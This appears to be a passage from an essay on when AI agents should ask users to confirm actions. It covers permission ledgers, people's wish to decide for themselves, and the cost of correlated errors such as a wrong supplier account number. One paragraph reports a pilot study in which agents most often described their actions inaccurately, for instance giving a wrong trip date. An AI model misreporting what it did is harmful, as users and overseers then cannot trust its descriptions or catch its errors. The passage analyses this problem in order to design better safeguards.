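A confirmation can be useful as proof even if the user doesn't read it. A shop or bank may want evidence that she authorised a $20 payment, even though asking her isn't worthwhile under the rule. Sometimes the agent can provide this evidence without interrupting her, by showing a mandate she approved earlier. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permission ledger that records what she has authorised, for what purpose and until when. The ledger changes only when she verifiably gives, changes or withdraws permission, so the agent can't infer permission from her accepting something similar last week. Much like a legal formality, the ledger separates an act that grants authority from behaviour that merely suggests she wouldn't mind.

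The rule also accounts only for users' ability to catch mistakes, not their wish to decide for themselves. A woman may want to approve her resignation email even if her agent can predict exactly what she would write. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports experiments in which a large majority of people valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit to them. Yan's participants may have felt the same way, since those who could set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This wish to decide is a good reason to let people choose which actions need their approval, but it doesn't show that they will notice when something is wrong.

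Finally, the rule treats the agent's mistake and the user's chance of noticing it as independent, and they often aren't. In a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent did and how it described what it did. In one case the description gave 4 July as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A user who saw only the description would have missed the error even if she checked carefully. Users are more likely to catch such errors if the facts in the prompt come from a source other than the agent, as with the bank's separate check on a purchase.

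One misunderstanding can also make many actions go wrong. If the agent has the wrong account number for a supplier, fifty payments of $20 may all go to the wrong place. Asking about the first payment could then prevent a loss of $1,000, and at the original figures the question would be worth $1.00 instead of $0.02. Once the owner has checked the account number, there is little reason to ask about the other 49.
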